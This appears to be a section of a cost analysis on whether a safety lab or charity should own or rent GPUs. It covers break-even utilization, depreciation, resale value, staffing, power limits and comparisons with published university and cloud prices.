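Each row below changes only the assumption it names and leaves out the cost of capital. "Never" means owning costs more than renting even if every GPU is always busy. $2.74 is the October 2026 price in completed rentals, and $3.53 is the median advertised price. The $2.00 column shows what happens if rental prices fall again.

| Assumptions | Cost per available hour | Break-even at $2.00 | Break-even at $2.74 | Break-even at $3.53 |
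|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $2.00 | 100% | 73% | 57% |
| Three years of use | $2.30 | Never | 84% | 65% |
| Six years of use | $1.69 | 85% | 62% | 48% |
| No resale value | $2.22 | Never | 81% | 63% |
| Resale at 50% | $1.65 | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Hosting costs double | $2.32 | Never | 85% | 66% |
| 16 GPUs, half an engineer | $2.17 | Never | 79% | 62% |
| 256 GPUs, two engineers | $1.64 | 82% | 60% | 46% |
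| Somebody else pays the staff | $1.46 | 73% | 53% | 41% |

The rental price affects the break-even point most, and it is the figure the buyer knows least about. A lab that normally rents from Lambda at $3.99 per GPU-hour would break even on owned hardware at 50% utilization, while one that can find a reliable provider at $2.39 would need 84%. For a small cluster, staffing is the next most important factor. Two engineers looking after 256 GPUs cost 18 cents per available GPU-hour, but one and a half engineers looking after only 64 cost three times that.

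Doubling the hosting cost isn't far-fetched. SemiAnalysis lists data-centre space among the things that AI demand made more expensive in early 2026.

Published rules of thumb are in the same range. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) suggests buying only if utilization will stay above roughly 60% for several years. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has a reason to set a high threshold, but the example also gives 60% for 256 GPUs. IntuitionLabs estimates that an H100 pays for itself after 18 to 24 months of nearly constant use, after accounting for power, cooling and networking. The example's figures, with a rent of $2.74, give 25 months without staff and 33 with them. Since salaries add eight months here, it is worth checking whether a break-even estimate includes them.

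### How long a GPU keeps its value

In accounting, depreciation spreads a machine's cost over its expected life. On a straight-line schedule, a $40,000 GPU costs $10,000 a year over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. The choice of lifespan changes a company's reported profits but not what it paid. A lab deciding whether to buy needs to know how long it will actually want the machine, and people often estimate this from cloud companies' depreciation schedules.

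According to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*, the cloud company Nebius depreciates its GPUs over four years to allow for Nvidia's frequent new designs and a possible collapse in resale prices. CoreWeave uses six years because it expects old GPUs to earn money on less demanding work. With no resale value, extending the schedule from four years to six lowers the example's break-even from 81% to 67%.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks long depreciation schedules hide costs. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro called this worry overdone, partly because new software also speeds up older chips.

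GPUs rarely wear out in four years. Zeoli points out that Google retired its last P100s, an old Nvidia model, after nine years and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, neither because the chips had failed. The better argument for a short life is that a new chip can do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody wants to rent the old one.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* made that argument in December 2025, when H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35. It described these prices as little more than running costs, and predicted that newer chips would make H100s uneconomical wherever electrical power was scarce. The claim about running costs was too strong even then. If an H100 costs about 40 cents an hour to run, as Zeoli estimates, its owner was making about $1.70 an hour above running costs.

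Rents then rose, and SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Zeoli follows an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At the March 2026 contract price, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years, well above its straight-line depreciation of $6,667 a year over six years.

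Even A100s still bring in rental income. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, they rented for $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, and CoreWeave has signed a contract for some of them that runs into 2029, when the chips will be about nine years old.

Resale prices also held up better than six-year straight-line depreciation implies. In March 2026, the 40-gigabyte A100 sold second-hand for $1,900, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It cost $12,000 at its launch in May 2020, so the six-year schedule would have put it at about $330. The B200, one of the newest chips, was selling for 158% of its original price, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

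These figures come from a shortage, so they are a poor guide to how fast machines usually lose value. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that a price from one moment can mislead in either direction. Burry may yet be right about chips bought at 2026 prices. Nvidia argues that its A100s are on course for ten years of useful life, and it has offered to support the resale value of GPUs in some financing deals, but that support covers at most 25% of a deal.

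### What a charity could get for old GPUs

Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's value to an owner who uses it from the price a buyer would pay for it. A safety lab that keeps using its GPUs gets the first kind of value, since each hour of use replaces an hour it would have rented. The resale price matters only when the lab closes, moves to newer chips or runs out of work for the old ones.

A GPU's resale price depends as much on the age of the model as on its years of use. Cao and colleagues fitted second-hand prices with the curve P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price and t is months since release. For the V100, τ is 48.3 and β is 2.43, which gives 37% of the launch price four years after release and less than 1% after eight. For the A100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66, which gives 73% after four years and 13% after six. Both curves are guesswork for the first three years because they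 had no prices from that period. The later prices come from eBay listings.

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so a lab that buys one now and sells it in 2030 will be selling an eight-year-old model, worth almost nothing on both curves. The 20% resale value in the example is therefore cautious for a chip bought soon after release but optimistic for an H100 bought in late 2026. The "no resale value" row, with its break-even of 81%, fits that purchase better.

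Selling also takes work. IntuitionLabs reports prices of $6,000 to $22,000 for used H100s, too wide a range to budget with, and cautions that one such range rests on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data, not completed sales. Princeton CITP notes that buyers of used chips need power, cooling and expertise, so many potential buyers are companies with old chips of their own to sell. Linda Li of Re-Teck, which handles retired hardware, argues that owners have to plan for resale before first switching the machines on (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). For a charity, this could mean keeping maintenance records, checking whether the warranty transfers, and agreeing with its funder who keeps the proceeds.

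Professional lenders don't count on resale. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's lenders had agreed to a six-year straight-line schedule with no resale value, and that the loan terms forbid selling the servers in the ordinary course of business. Cloud companies rarely dismantle a rack once it is running, and they make money from old GPUs by renting them out.

A charity could do the same, but it would need customers, billing and support, and in the United States it might owe tax on the profit. It would also earn less per hour than CoreWeave because its running costs are higher. In the 64-GPU example, hosting, maintenance and staff come to $1.08 an hour, excluding the GPU itself, compared with Zeoli's 40 cents for power and space alone. When a chip's rent falls to $1.02 an hour, as it has for the cheapest A100s, CoreWeave can still make money on it, while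 the charity would save money by switching it off and renting. A useful life of six years may therefore be right for CoreWeave but too long for a small lab.

The same arithmetic limits the appeal of buying used GPUs. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s in 2024 for about $32,000, and estimated that an identical one would cost $22,000 in March 2026. A new eight-B200 system costs $600,000. They ran the cluster for a year and served a 70-billion-parameter model on it at a useful speed. But if each V100 and its share of the server and cooling draws 400 watts, the electricity costs about $45,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the price of the machines. Cao and colleagues conclude that total costs are favourable only where electricity is cheap. They also had to write their own software to run the model efficiently, and Nvidia's current tools no longer support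 the V100. A safety group with cheap power and a keen engineer could run evaluations on such a cluster, but most groups would do better to rent.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the GPUs arrive on the day the lab pays for them. IntuitionLabs reports waits of three to seven months for some of Nvidia's newer GPUs in early 2026. If the 64 GPUs arrive six months late and the lab has already hired its engineers, it pays them $150,000 to wait, which adds about 7 cents to every GPU-hour over the next four years. Losing months at the start of a chip's life also costs more than losing them at the end, because its rent is usually highest when it is new. Zeoli's H100 would earn half of its six-year revenue in the first two years.

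The price can also change during the paperwork. The University of Arizona lets researchers buy nodes for its cluster, but the market is so volatile that the university can no longer lock in prices and gets a new quote for each purchase. A grant budgeted for exactly eight nodes could therefore buy only seven.

Hardware failures are probably less of a worry than many buyers expect. Zeoli calculates that the Delta supercomputer in Illinois replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. At the H100 rate, a 64-GPU cluster loses one card about every two years. That rate is based on only two replaced cards, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but even six failures in four years would use less than half of the example's $512,000 maintenance budget. Errors that stop a job are much more common. Meta's figures from training Llama 3 imply about six GPU-related stoppages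 a year on 64 GPUs, but most need only a restart, so they take up an engineer's time more than the parts budget.

That makes the engineer the hardest part to replace. In practice, one and a half people means one person who understands the cluster and one who helps. If the first leaves and the machines are down for three months, the lab loses about 140,000 GPU-hours that cost it $280,000. Specialist help is cheaper. University computing centres list rates of $150 to $336 an hour, so 20 hours a week for three months would cost $39,000 to $87,000. A lab should arrange this help in advance, because someone new will take weeks to learn an undocumented cluster.

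Power can limit a cluster's size before money does. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and the rest of the server, 64 H100s need about 90 kilowatts. A lab that has been promised 90 kilowatts and later wants B200s will have to switch off working H100s to free up power for them, which reduces the years of use in the formula.

Models may also outgrow the machines. A model with a trillion parameters would occupy half of the example cluster just to run, while two nodes of B200s would be enough. Second-hand buyers already pay more for memory. In Cao and colleagues' prices, an A100 with 80 gigabytes sold for $5,800, three times as much as one with 40. If a fifth of the lab's work moves to rented B200s in the third year, utilization of a cluster that was at its 73% break-even drops to 58%, and the lab pays for both the cluster and the rented machines.

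The formula favours renting in one respect, because it assumes that the lab could have rented GPUs at $2.74 whenever it wanted them. In March 2026, the lab often couldn't have rented any.

### How the result compares with published costs

The University of Pennsylvania offers a good test of the formula because it publishes an unsubsidised price for its own B200s. PARCC, the university's computing centre, charges $4.51 per GPU-hour without a subsidy and $1.00 with one, at rates that run until June 2027. At $75,000 per B200, and with maintenance at the same 5% of the price, the formula gives about $3.00 per available hour. A cluster that was busy 66% of the time would have to charge $4.51 per hour of use to recover that. Penn doesn't publish its utilization alongside the rates, so this suggests that the formula is reasonable but doesn't prove it. Nvidia reports B200 rental prices of about $5.30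 to $7.05, so researchers at Penn would save 15% to 36% even at the unsubsidised price.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a system with eight B300s at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.89 per available GPU-hour. It doesn't list staff costs, and adding the example's 54 cents for staff brings the hourly cost to $3.43. This also fits the formula, given that the B300 is a newer and more expensive chip.

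For older chips, South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* sets a rate equivalent to $0.84 per A100-hour, just below Zeoli's range for A100 rentals. Duke University School of Medicine charges $3.50 per hour for a GPU on its own cluster, but its price list doesn't name the GPU model, so the figure is hard to use. Neither price shows how much of the hardware the university bought with other funds.

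Voltage Park is the closest thing to a nonprofit test. It had about 80 staff and 36,000 GPUs while a charity owned it. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, staffing would have added about 5 cents per GPU-hour, and the formula then gives a total cost of $1.51 per available GPU-hour. Voltage Park's prices started at $1.99, which would have covered its costs at 76% utilization, but nobody outside the company knows whether it covered them.

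Many university rates are far below the full cost. Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge* lists $0.25 per H100-hour for larger projects and describes the rate as subsidised. In San Diego, SDSC's *TSCC Condo* programme runs researchers' own GPU nodes for $4,668 a year, or $7,468 for groups outside the University of California, and the fee includes labour and utilities. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an eight-H100 node running constantly would use about $9,800 of electricity a year, so either the centre expects smaller nodes or somebody else is paying part of the bill.

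Subsidies like these can change the decision for a university lab. Tufts' *HPC Cluster Contribute Nodes* prices a server with eight H200s at about $350,000, and the university supplies the space, power, network and operations. University of Colorado Boulder's *Blanca Condo Cluster* is similar, and owners there pay nothing beyond the purchase for the first five years. Over five years with no resale, the Tufts server would cost the lab $1.00 per available GPU-hour. H200s rent for $3.72 an hour or more at specialist clouds, so the lab would break even at 27% utilization, which it could reach without careful scheduling. At Arizona State, other researchers can use a lab's idle nodes for jobs of up to four hours. But the lab has to pay for repairs once the warranty ends.

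American universities usually charge overhead on cloud bills but not on equipment, which also favors owning for their labs. At a 50% overhead rate, an H100-hour priced at $2.74 costs the grant $4.11. Overhead would also add 50% to the cost of hosting, maintenance and salaries, but the break-even in the 64-GPU example would still fall from 73% to 62%.

An independent nonprofit usually pays for its own space and engineers, so it should budget with the full formula. A funder supporting a lab at Tufts can buy the server and let the university pay for the rest.
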